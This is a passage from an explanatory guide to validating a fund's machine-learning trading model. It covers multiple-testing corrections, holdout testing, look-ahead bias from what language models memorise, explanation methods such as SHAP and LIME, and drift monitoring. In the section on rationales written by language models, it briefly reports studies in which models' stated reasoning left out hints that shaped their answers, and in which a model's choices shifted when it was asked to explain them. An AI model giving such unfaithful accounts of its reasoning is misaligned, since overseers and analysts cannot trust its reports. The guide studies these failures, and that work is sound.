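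Suppose the fictional fund has five years of daily returns that follow a bell curve, and a ratio of 1.0. If the developers tried only this one model, the hurdle is zero and the formula gives 98.7%. If they tried 100, and the variants' scores differed only as much as luck would make them, the hurdle is 1.13 and the formula gives 38%. The returns are identical in both cases, so a validator who sees only the returns can't tell which figure applies. After 100 variants, the fund would need a ratio of about 1.87 to reach the usual 95%. With its actual ratio of 1.0, the result falls below 95% once the developers have tried three independent variants.

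A result of 95% means that a search through worthless strategies would rarely produce a record this good, not that the strategy has a 95% chance of working. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this misreading among five common errors and extends the method to returns that depend on the previous day's.

Some researchers publish unflattering results. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tests 901 rules for trading PepsiCo's shares against Coca-Cola's. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 42%, which is no better than the best of 901 worthless rules might do by luck.

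Many investors halve any back-tested Sharpe ratio. Harvey (2013), a finance professor at Duke University, proposed a cut that depends on the number of tests, and the published version, *Backtesting*, calls the usual 50% a serious mistake. One way to allow for 100 tests is to multiply the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that good by luck, by 100. For a five-year back-test, this reduces a ratio of 1.0 to zero and a ratio of 2.0 to 1.5. Halving would give 0.5 and 1.0 instead, which cuts the weaker ratio too little and the stronger one too much.

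### Counting variants that resemble each other

The weak point of the formula is N, the number of variants tried. If the developers change a setting from 20 days to 21, they get almost the same portfolio, so counting it as a new variant overstates how widely they searched.

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, measured how large this effect can be. Language models proposed up to 100 trading strategies in each of 53 searches, and the strategies were tested on past data. Judged by their returns, 100 strategies were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones. If the fund's 100 variants were equivalent to seven independent ones, with the same spread of scores, its deflated ratio would be 80% instead of 38%. The formula can't determine which count is right, so this large difference depends on the validator's judgement.

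Adding variants can also lower the hurdle. If the developers add 100 variants that all score exactly the average, N doubles, which raises the bracketed factor by 9%, but the spread of scores falls by 29%. The hurdle drops from 1.13 to 0.87, so the fund's score of 1.0 now clears it. Gençay proposes setting a minimum for V in advance, or never letting the hurdle fall. A validator who works from the finished log can remove near-copies before she calculates V, but should keep the full count for N if she wants to be cautious.

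Gençay also built the hurdle into the search. Of the 37 searches that had to clear it, 36 reported no strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. None of the selected strategies, with or without the hurdle, had a ratio reliably above zero on later data. For the share strategies, the later data covered only four years, so even a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would usually have failed that test. The hurdle usually stopped the system from recommending strategies without enough evidence, but it didn't help the system find better ones.

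The deflated ratio also assumes that the back-test's arithmetic is correct. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still show materially different Sharpe ratios in different back-testing software. The formula will not reveal coding errors such as those in the Transamerica case either.

### Testing on later data

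The usual safeguard against a lucky choice is out-of-sample testing, in which developers build the model on one part of the history and test it on another. With ten years of data, the fund might build on the first eight and keep the last two for testing, as the holdout.

Walk-forward testing suits a model that the fund retrains every year. The developers train it on data from 2012–2016 and simulate trading in 2017, then train it on 2013–2017 and simulate 2018, and so on. They join the test years into one record, in which each simulated trade comes from a model trained only on earlier data.

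The developers need to leave a gap between the training and test years. The fund's model forecasts a month ahead, so a training example from 15 December 2016 includes returns up to the middle of January 2017. Unless they drop the last month of training examples, the model learns from returns in the test period.

A walk-forward record can still be the best of many attempts. If the developers see a bad 2020, change the model and run the test again, they have begun fitting it to the test years. Bailey and colleagues argue that a holdout can't show whether a back-test is representative, because it doesn't account for the number of variants tried. That seems too strong for a holdout that the developers use once, on one final model. Luck in the first eight years doesn't carry over to the last two, so the number of earlier variants doesn't matter. But few holdouts are used only once. If the developers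 try 20 worthless versions on a two-year holdout, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of 1.32 on average.

A holdout can influence later versions of a model without anyone cheating. A validator who rejects a model and says only "it failed on the holdout" has given the developers some information that their next version will use. One remedy from machine-learning contests is to limit this feedback. Gençay tried a version that tells the searching model only whether a candidate beat the previous best by at least 0.10.

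Developers also know what happened during the holdout period. Anyone building a model in 2026 knows that shares crashed and recovered in 2020, and may design one that happens to buy the dip. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who avoided this problem by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results for the following six months.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, applied most of these safeguards. They tested whether language models that read company news could forecast how shares in S&P 500 companies would perform. Before looking at any results for 2026, they wrote down their hypotheses and locked the plan and code with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. They sealed the 2026 prices in software that logged every access and released the outcomes once.

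The researchers' main measure was the daily rank correlation between forecasts and price moves, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ranking. For the model they had tuned themselves, it was 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters of 2025. On the sealed test, from January to July 2026, it was 0.020, too small to distinguish confidently from zero. Seven months is a short test, so there may still be a weak signal. No planned strategy survived trading costs and the deflated ratio, which accounted for the 545 recorded trials.

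After seeing the test results, the researchers searched for conditions under which the signal worked better. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, eight passed a strict rule in both validation quarters, and the trading versions had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. On the 2026 data, five of the eight changed sign and every trading version lost money after costs. A validator would have found it hard to reject these strategies on the 2025 evidence alone, since they had worked in two separate quarters.

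### Language models and the memory of past markets

Withholding test-period prices doesn't help if a model's training text already describes what happened. The fund's ranking model learns from numbers, but the developers might use a language model to turn news headlines into an extra input. If they then back-tested the ranking model on 2020, the language model would have been trained on articles written in 2021 and later, many of which report how share prices reacted to the 2020 news.

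Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias, because the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) store information about later events.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) devised a simple test in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from Meta, a company's name, ticker and a date, but no news, and asked whether the share rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". A model with no memory of the date should choose "unknown".

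For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan the day before, and its shares traded up by roughly 318%. Across all companies, the model put substantial probability on "up" or "down" for the years covered by its training data, and almost none after that data ended in December 2023.

They then tested whether this memory affected forecasts made from real headlines. In the years covered by the training data, when the model rated a headline one step more positive, the next-day return tended to be 0.21 percentage points higher. Where the model's recall was one standard deviation stronger, this effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. On headlines from 2024, after training ended, recall made no measurable difference. A validator can run the same test if the supplier shares the probabilities behind the model's answers.

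A more expensive approach is to train models only on text from before the period being tested. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models, each only on text collected up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. They used the models to classify 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a share, then simulated buying shares with good headlines and shorting those with bad ones. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when a model from the previous year classified each headline, and 3.65 when the 2024 model classified all of them.

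About 12% of the higher ratio therefore came from knowledge of the future, and most of the apparent skill remained without it. Larger models can store more, so the inflation may be greater for the models that funds use. A ratio of 3.20 also does not show how much a portfolio that changes daily would really earn. The one-day strategies that Dehkordi and colleagues tested traded about four times their capital every day, and trading costs determined whether they made money.

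Hiding a company's identity is an easier fix, but it works poorly because details such as a drug approval or a store count can still reveal it. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, tickers, people, dates and price moves from the news, then asked each model to pick the company from four in the same industry. Commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases and an open model in 32%, against 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company had.

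A model can recognise a company without remembering its returns. Masking failed to hide the companies, but there is little sign in this experiment that recognising them improved the forecasts. When the researchers put the names back, one commercial model's rank correlation barely changed, from 0.026 to 0.029. The three commercial models carried through to the 2026 test all came out that October, and their suppliers do not disclose the training data, so the researchers plan a further test on news published since.

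Testing a model only on dates after its training data end is the cleanest method, but it leaves little data. With six months of returns, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is 1.41, so it is hard to tell a good strategy from a worthless one. A fund that replaces its language model twice a year never gets more than six months of test data, because each new model was trained on news from the months before its release.

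Li and colleagues tried to suppress the memory instead. Their method finds a prompt that makes a model draw on remembered outcomes, then reduces the influence of those outcomes when the model answers, without retraining it. Across eleven models, the correlation between their rankings on older data and after the training cutoff rose from 0.779 to 0.846. This makes back-tests a somewhat better guide for choosing between models, but it doesn't show that the memory has gone.

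In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) describe a system of 44 language-model agents that chooses a mix of shares, bonds and other assets. They accept that nobody can fully back-test such a system. They simulated the chosen mix over 1996–2026, but this tests one fixed portfolio and gives little evidence of whether the agents choose well.

### What happens after a signal is published

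Many of the fund's inputs, such as the finding that shares which have risen lately tend to keep rising, probably come from academic papers. The researchers had their own reasons to report the best result, and other investors have since read the papers.

McLean and Pontiff (2016) compared the returns on 97 published predictors before and after publication. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original papers' data and their publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of lucky findings, since the papers had not yet been published, and attribute the further fall to investors trading on the published findings.

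If the fund's ratio of 1.0 came entirely from years before publication, a 58% cut in returns would leave 0.42 at the same volatility, and trading and borrowing costs would reduce that to 0.22. This estimate is crude because the 58% is an average for single predictors and the fund combines many. A validator can get a better estimate by finding the publication date of each input and comparing its returns before and after that date.

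Later researchers disagree about how much of this literature is false. Dehkordi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hou and others among the evidence that many published predictors fail when researchers repeat the work. They contrast it with a 2023 study by Jensen and others, which found that most hold up once the evidence is combined properly. That finding is a good reason not to dismiss every published signal as luck, but it doesn't contradict the decline, because a real predictor can still pay half as much once everyone knows about it.

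### Trials that nobody recorded

A validator can't work out the number of trials from the model alone, so the developers have to supply it. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding it to an old fraud. A supposed expert emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month he drops those who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row and may trust him with their savings, and they can't tell from their emails that the other 10,230 people each received a wrong one.

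A firm can avoid much of this by logging every run automatically from the first day. Dehkordi and colleagues did so, and their count rose from 545 to 1,620 during the later search. If no log exists, the validator can look at old code and computing bills, but they won't show the ideas a developer dropped after glancing at a chart, or the tests a former colleague ran on a laptop. Signals bought from a vendor usually come with no count. The validator can still estimate how many variants would make the result unremarkable, which is about 45 for the fund. She can then ask whether the team could plausibly have tried fewer.

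A fund cannot count the trials that other firms have run. *Backtesting* cites a count of at least 316 factors that researchers had already tested as explanations of share returns, and that count covers only public work. Hedge funds have studied the same price history for decades. If a developer hears at a conference that some ratio predicts returns, tests it once and finds that it works, the fund's log will show one trial, even though the speaker may have tried hundreds. Such searches are also getting cheaper. Gençay paid about $2 to $7 per hundred strategies.

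Returns that arrive after the developers have frozen the model don't have this problem, because nobody could have searched them, but they accumulate slowly. López de Prado calculates that a fund with a recorded Sharpe ratio of 1.0 needs 2.7 years of daily returns before an investor can be 95% confident that its true ratio is above zero, and almost 11 years for the same confidence that it is above 0.5.

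## Reading explanations of what the model does

A long record of returns, live or simulated, doesn't show what a model has learned. The fund's model combines 50 numbers about each company through thousands of small rules that no person wrote, so the validator would learn little by reading them. She uses explanation methods instead. Most of these change the model's inputs and record how the forecast changes, without examining the rules inside.

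### Ways to explain a forecast

Permutation importance measures how much a model depends on one input overall. The validator uses past data to measure how well the model's ranking of the 1,000 shares matched the returns that followed, for example a rank correlation of 0.04. She then shuffles one column, such as the six-month return, so that the pump maker might get a bank's number, and runs the model again without retraining it. If the correlation falls to 0.03, the column's importance is 0.01. She repeats the shuffle several times and averages the results. One weakness is that shuffling creates companies that could not exist. A share at its highest price of the year may receive a six-month return of −70%, a combination that was not in the model's training data.

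Feature attribution explains one forecast at a time. The usual tool is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a 1953 idea of the game theorist Lloyd Shapley for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the inputs are the players and the forecast is the gain. The attribution of input j, out of n inputs, is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

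S is a set of inputs other than j, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum runs over every such set. v(S) is the model's forecast when the inputs in S have their true values and the rest have a baseline value, such as the average across companies. The second bracket is how much the forecast changes when input j is added to S. The first bracket weights each set so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

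Suppose the pump maker's forecast of 0.6% depends on two inputs, its recent return and its cheapness relative to profits. The forecast is 0 with both at the baseline, 0.3% with only the recent return added, 0.1% with only cheapness added, and 0.6% with both. Each input's attribution is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The recent return adds 0.3 or 0.5, so its attribution is 0.4. Cheapness adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its attribution is 0.2. The attributions add up to the forecast, but they don't predict what would happen if one input changed. If the recent return dropped to its baseline, the forecast would fall by 0.5, not 0.4.

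With 50 inputs there are about 560 trillion sets for each input, so software samples them or uses an exact shortcut for models built from decision trees.

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single case. The best-known version, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the pump maker's data and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

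LIME's formula may fit the model badly. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with SHAP on a single classifier. LIME's median R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the formula reproduces, was 0.545, and a fifth of its explanations scored below 0.5. SHAP's numbers added up to the prediction almost perfectly in all 3,240 cases, but the method guarantees this, so it is not evidence that the numbers are stable. Grouping numerical inputs into bands changed SHAP's attributions more than LIME's.

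A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For instance, if the pump maker's six-month return had been 7% instead of 11%, the company would have ranked 140th and the fund would not have bought more. The validator can check this by entering 7% and rerunning the model. But several counterfactuals usually exist, and somebody chooses which one to show. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank that tells a rejected borrower she needs a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. The bank leaves out that the model would also have approved her if she were a man.

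The same idea works for forecasts made from news. In *Can News Predict the Market?*, Karaoglu and Gowda (2026) removed the most influential articles one by one until the forecast changed. The median forecast changed after ten removals, but about one in ten changed after only one. In those cases, a portfolio manager could reasonably read the article before trading.

Finally, a language model can explain a forecast in prose. It may turn another model's attributions into a paragraph for a research note, or it may answer a question about why it made its own forecast.

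### Two identical inputs

Suppose two vendors sell the fund the same analysts' profit forecasts, so that two of its inputs are always identical. For the pump maker, both equal 2, against a baseline of 0. One model uses only the first input, and another adds half of each. Both predict 2, and they agree on every company on every past date, so they have the same back-test and the same deflated Sharpe ratio. Yet the attributions are (2, 0) for one and (1, 1) for the other. A third model, which doubles the first input and subtracts the second, also predicts 2:

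| Model | Prediction | Attribution to first input | Attribution to second input | Prediction if the first feed fails and sends 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the first minus the second | 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |

Every attribution in the table is correct. They differ because the models compute their predictions differently, as the last column shows. Treating them as facts about the data would be a mistake. If the fund cancelled the second vendor's contract because of the 0 in the first row, the first model would work as before, but the developers might get (0, 2) the next time they trained it.

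Some versions of SHAP fill in a missing input from correlated inputs instead of using the baseline. They would give (1, 1) for all three models, because each vendor's number can be inferred from the other's. The result is stable, but it attributes part of the first model's output to a number that the model does not use.

Few real inputs are identical, but many are similar, such as a share's six-month and 12-month returns. Retraining a model with different random numbers can move weight from one input to the other with hardly any change in accuracy. Statisticians call the existence of many different but about equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

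Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful (match what each model does), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (put every pair in order) at the same time. If one model depends more on input A and an equally good one depends more on input B, any fixed order of A and B is wrong for one of them.

They also checked how often this happens by training 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs came out in the opposite order of importance in more than 10% of the models. Among datasets with 20 or more inputs the figure was 93%, so the fund, which has 50, should expect the problem. But correlation alone doesn't cause it. In a set of consumer loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history were strongly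 correlated, but age mattered about three times as much, and the order never changed.

The top of a ranking of inputs tends to be more reliable than the middle. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, again changing only the seed. The models were almost equally accurate. Credit limit ranked first among 79 inputs in 96 of the models, but one input from the middle of the list took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. A standard measure of agreement between the 100 rankings was 0.98 out of 1, so it would have hidden this variation. Explanations of a language model can also vary from one call to the next. *Shapley in Context* (2026) measures how much different risks contribute to a model's reading of company risk disclosures. Across calls, credit risk kept the same rank for Silicon Valley Bank but moved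 by about half a place on average for Wells Fargo.

Explanations can also change with the type of model. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four independent inputs and used SHAP to explain five models that predicted the scores accurately. All five explanations ranked the two most important inputs in the right order, but two reversed the other pair, whose true importance was nearly equal.

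Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of about 25 retrained models. In a German credit dataset, this cut how often one pair of inputs changed order from 40% to zero. The drawbacks are that inputs of similar importance come out as ties, and that the average describes 25 models when only one of them is trading. The fund should use the average to decide which data to keep paying for, but it needs the live model's own attributions to find out why that model bought the pump maker last night.

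### Leaks, wrong signs and hidden bets

Attributions are most useful when they show that a model depends on something it shouldn't. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) repeats a common warning that black-box models often get the right answer for the wrong reason, so they do well in training and badly in practice. Suppose a vendor has backfilled scores for companies that later grew large. The fund's model could learn that having any score at all predicts a good return, and the back-test would look excellent. But permutation importance would rank "score available" near the top, and a validator who knows how the vendor chooses companies would see that this column contains information about the future.

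Signs are worth checking in the same way. Before looking at any charts, the validator writes down which direction she expects for each input, then calculates, across the 1,000 companies, whether higher values of an input go with higher attributions. Suppose the model raises its forecast when customers' unpaid bills grow faster than sales, usually a warning that a company is struggling to collect its money. A programmer may have turned the ratio upside down. An unexpected sign can also have a harmless cause. In the table above, the third model has a negative attribution for a profit forecast only because it counts the other copy twice. Some inputs have no single direction. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, explained a model of loan defaults and found that income had its more common sign for only 53% of applicants.

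Attributions can also reveal a bet that the fund's limits don't prevent. The optimiser can put only so much money into one industry, but the pump maker, a pipeline builder and a bank that lends to drillers belong to three industries. If the validator adds up the attributions over the fund's 100 largest purchases and finds that sensitivity to the oil price contributes the most, the fund has a large bet on oil. The risk officer can confirm this by checking how the fund's past returns moved with the oil price.

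All of these checks require a reviewer who knows what a sensible answer looks like. Even that reviewer cannot judge an attribution for an input labelled only "factor 37".

### Causes, and whether the pattern will last

An accurate explanation of the model can still be a poor explanation of the market. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person isn't creditworthy. Similarly, the reasons the model ranked the pump maker 35th may not be reasons its share will rise. Suppose companies that advertised many jobs did well in the training years, mainly because most of them were software companies and software did well. SHAP would correctly attribute 0.2% of a forecast to job adverts, but the fund couldn't tell from that number that a pump maker with the same adverts gets no benefit.

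An attribution also doesn't show whether the pattern the model relies on will continue. Li proved that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some cases, and that a small shift in the data towards those cases is enough to expose the error. A validator who checked a LIME formula on last year's shares can't assume that it still describes the model after a crash.

An input can also move the portfolio a lot without earning anything. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) traced each input's effect from the portfolio weights through trading costs to the Sharpe ratio, for two models that traded shares daily from 2006 to 2024. Some short-term signals helped before trading costs but hurt after them, because they caused so much trading. About 10% of the yearly contributions to the Sharpe ratio were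 statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. So for most inputs in most years, the record wasn't enough to tell whether the input had helped.

Liang and colleagues still managed to use the attributions, without retraining the models, by giving less weight to inputs that had hurt results in earlier years and more to those that had helped. The neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83, mainly because its daily trading halved. This is good evidence that past attributions can identify inputs that cause wasteful trading, since that effect persisted from year to year. The other model's ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.76, mostly because its returns before costs improved, and this gain required averaging the attributions over both models.

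### Reasons that a language model writes

A written rationale is easier to read and believe than a table of attributions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes a plausible rationale, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which reflects what produced the decision. An analyst who signs a fund's research notes can judge only whether the rationale is plausible.

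*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can describe their own use of financial data. Four open models predicted company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of securities licences. The researchers asked each model whether an input would raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, and compared the answer with SHAP values calculated from the model's predictions. The best model was right for 57% of inputs, against 33% for guessing, and the other three scored between 29% and 47%. The researchers suspect that the models answered from the names of the inputs, such as "profit", which sounds good however the model uses it. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

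Studies of stronger models raise a similar doubt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which hints added to questions clearly changed the models' answers, but the models often did not mention the hints in their stated reasoning. Similarly, if a headline's wording influenced the fund's language model, its rationale might mention only the company's margins.

Asking for reasons may also change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), language models chose between risky options, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose consistently either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices shifted, as did Qwen3-30B-Thinking's when it had to give a mathematical explanation. If a fund lets a model trade without giving reasons and asks for them only during an audit, it may therefore get an explanation of a choice that the model would not have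 made when trading.

Language models do better when they only have to describe another model's attributions, but they can still get them wrong. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model an applicant's details and the four main drivers of the loan decision, with their directions, and told it to describe how at least three named inputs changed the risk. In one case they examined, the language model described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the attributions showed they lowered it.

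Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, found that a language model explained a forecasting model more accurately when ordinary software did the calculations first. The forecasting model used 30 characteristics of US shares, and the language model described how the importance of each had changed over six months. When the language model received only the raw monthly numbers, 70% of its factual claims matched the evidence. This rose to 90% when software had already calculated the changes and trends, and to 99.6% when the software also listed which characteristics had overtaken others in importance. The researchers checked the claims in a structured list that the language model produced alongside its prose, so they could have missed errors that appeared only in the prose.

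The fund could use the same method for its research notes. Software would do the arithmetic, compare the direction of every driver in the note with the attribution table, and reject the note if any did not match. This would catch Pratama and Tseng's error but not a misleading attribution, since a note that accurately reported either (2, 0) or (1, 1) would pass.

Consistent explanations are not strong evidence that a model's forecasts are accurate. Karaoglu and Gowda generated the rationale for each of 30 stock forecasts five times. The five versions were nearly the same, with an average similarity of 0.963 out of 1, and an automatic check found no invented facts. But none of the models behind the forecasts was right more often than always predicting no significant move, which was correct 48.4% of the time. Finding out whether such explanations help people make better decisions requires experiments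 on people.

### Models that people can read

Some researchers would avoid most of these problems by using models that need no separate explanation. Pratama and Tseng cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design. A linear formula is the simplest example. A more flexible one is the Explainable Boosting Machine, developed at Microsoft Research, which is an additive model:

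forecast = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₅₀(x₅₀)

Each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data, and the validator can plot all 50. If the curve for six-month returns jumps at exactly 10%, she can ask why. She also doesn't need SHAP or LIME to estimate each input's contribution to the pump maker's forecast, because the contributions are the terms of the formula. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), this type of model is about as accurate as leading black-box methods such as XGBoost and random forests, which combine hundreds of decision trees.

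A common objection to readable models is that they forecast worse, and there is some evidence of this for shares. Kim and colleagues compared four models on US shares from 2012 to 2023. The average monthly rank correlation between forecasts and returns was 0.017 for linear regression, 0.021 for ridge regression (a steadier version of it), and 0.036 for both random forest and XGBoost. If the fund's Sharpe ratio fell in the same proportion as the correlation, moving from XGBoost to ridge regression would cut it from 1.0 to 0.58 before costs, and from 0.8 to 0.38 after them. At 10% volatility, that is $42 million a year on a $1 billion fund, a loss managers are unlikely to accept. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and found that transparency mattered to them only once a system was accurate and compliant.

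But Kim and colleagues tested only straight-line formulas against tree models. They didn't try an additive model, whose curves might recover much of the difference. Extra complexity can also add little. Pratama and Tseng's combination of five models caught only six more defaults out of 1,422 than a single random forest. Li argues that the conflict between accuracy and explanation is not fundamental. He built a system in which a language model's explanations feed back into its predictions, and it beat standard models at predicting customer departures, patient survival and clicks on live-stream videos. None of these tasks resembles forecasting shares, where the signal is far weaker.

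The validator can see a readable model's weights directly, but identical inputs are a problem here too. A linear model would fit the data equally well with weights of 1 and 0 on the two profit forecasts or a half on each. Lasso, a popular method for simplifying linear models, tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest, so its short list of inputs can look meaningful when the choice was nearly arbitrary.

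The fund can test whether the black box is worth using by training an additive model on the same data and simulating both portfolios. If the black box performs much better after costs, the developers have a good reason to keep it. A small advantage is harder to interpret. Even if the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios over five years would be 0.2. The fund could therefore give up a readable model for an apparent gain of 0.2 that was due to chance.

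## Watching a live model for drift

Any model the fund chooses trades on patterns in past data, and those patterns can weaken or disappear. When they do, the forecasts still arrive every evening in the usual format, so an overseer has to find the problem by comparing the live model with the one she approved.

### Inputs, predictions and results

The fund's monitor has three layers. The input layer compares tonight's 50 numbers per company with the training data. The prediction layer checks the ranking for unusual changes. If eight of the top 100 shares usually drop out of the list overnight and tonight 45 do, someone should find out why before the fund trades. The results layer compares old forecasts with what the shares then did. The input and prediction checks are ready the same evening, but a one-month forecast can't be compared with its result for a month.

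Many teams neglect to track outcomes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations, including banks. Six groups tracked statistics on their models' predictions, five tracked inputs and four tracked outcomes. None of the three banking groups tracked outcomes, though two of them came from the same bank. Four of the seven groups relied mainly on manual checks and rarely acted on what they tracked.

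Banks have some excuse, because a loan can take years to go bad and a bank never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. But a fund can see from market prices how all 1,000 shares performed, including those it didn't buy.

### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the daily moves of US shares grew to several times their usual size. Any model that used recent volatility as an input received values that were rare in its training data.

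Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. In early 2021, small investors who organised online bought shares such as GameStop for reasons that had little to do with company accounts. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, simulated a model that ranked up to 100 US shares connected with AI. In 2021 the rank correlation between its 90-day forecasts and later returns averaged about −0.07, so the shares it ranked higher tended to do slightly worse. In 2024, when investors' enthusiasm moved from some AI shares to others, the average was about zero. Market volatility gave no warning in either year.

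Concept drift can also be slow, which makes it hard to catch because there is no particular day when the model breaks. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) examined signals from TimesFM, Google's public forecasting model, and found that returns declined steadily, with no sudden drop when Google released either version. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) found that strategies published more recently lose more of their Sharpe ratio, with the loss growing by about five percentage points for each later year of publication.

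If X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, data drift changes P(X) and concept drift changes P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. An overseer can measure a change in P(X) right away but has to wait for outcomes to measure a change in P(Y | X).

### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's borrowers resemble the ones in the data behind a credit model. A fund can apply it to any input:

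PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of the training data in bin j, Pⱼ is the share in that bin now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the validator splits the training data for six-month returns into five equal bins, from the worst performers to the best, and then counts how many of today's companies fall into each:

| Bin | Training data | Today | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
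| Lowest returns | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest returns | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. So 0.135 would justify a check, which here would probably show that the market has risen.

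The thresholds have a weak basis. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) attributes them to Lewis, an earlier writer on the subject. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. The thresholds also don't vary with sample size, and *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) reports that this produces too many alarms in small samples and too few in large ones.

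If nothing has changed and the companies are independent, the PSI multiplied by the number of companies roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With five bins and 50 companies, as in the fund's utilities, the PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance nearly three times in ten. With 1,000 companies, it exceeds 0.01 by chance less than once in 20, so a threshold of 0.1 would miss shifts with a PSI up to ten times what chance can easily explain.

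An ordinary significance test has the opposite fault, because with large samples it can flag a change too small to matter in practice. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 people in each sample. The test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%.

The PSI also ignores the order of the bins, so today's five percentages would give 0.135 in any arrangement, even with companies concentrated at both extremes. If a bin is empty, the index is infinite. The PSI covers one input at a time, so it misses changes in how inputs move together, which need other measures.

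PSI can miss drift in models that rank their inputs. Sanderink's model, like many others, converts each input into a percentile among that day's shares. A fifth of the shares therefore fall into each bin every day, so the PSI of the converted input stays near zero even in a crash. The validator has to calculate PSI on the raw inputs.

### Why input checks miss concept drift

Sanderink sets out the limit on input checks as a formula. Suppose an overseer wants to tell a period when the model works from a period when it doesn't, and uses only the inputs or numbers calculated from them. Her accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of period, satisfies

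accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

where δ measures how far the distribution of the inputs differs between the periods, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If only the meaning of the inputs has changed, δ is 0 and she does no better than a coin toss. The model's forecasts are calculated from the inputs too, and so are most measures of its confidence, so the prediction layer has the same limit.

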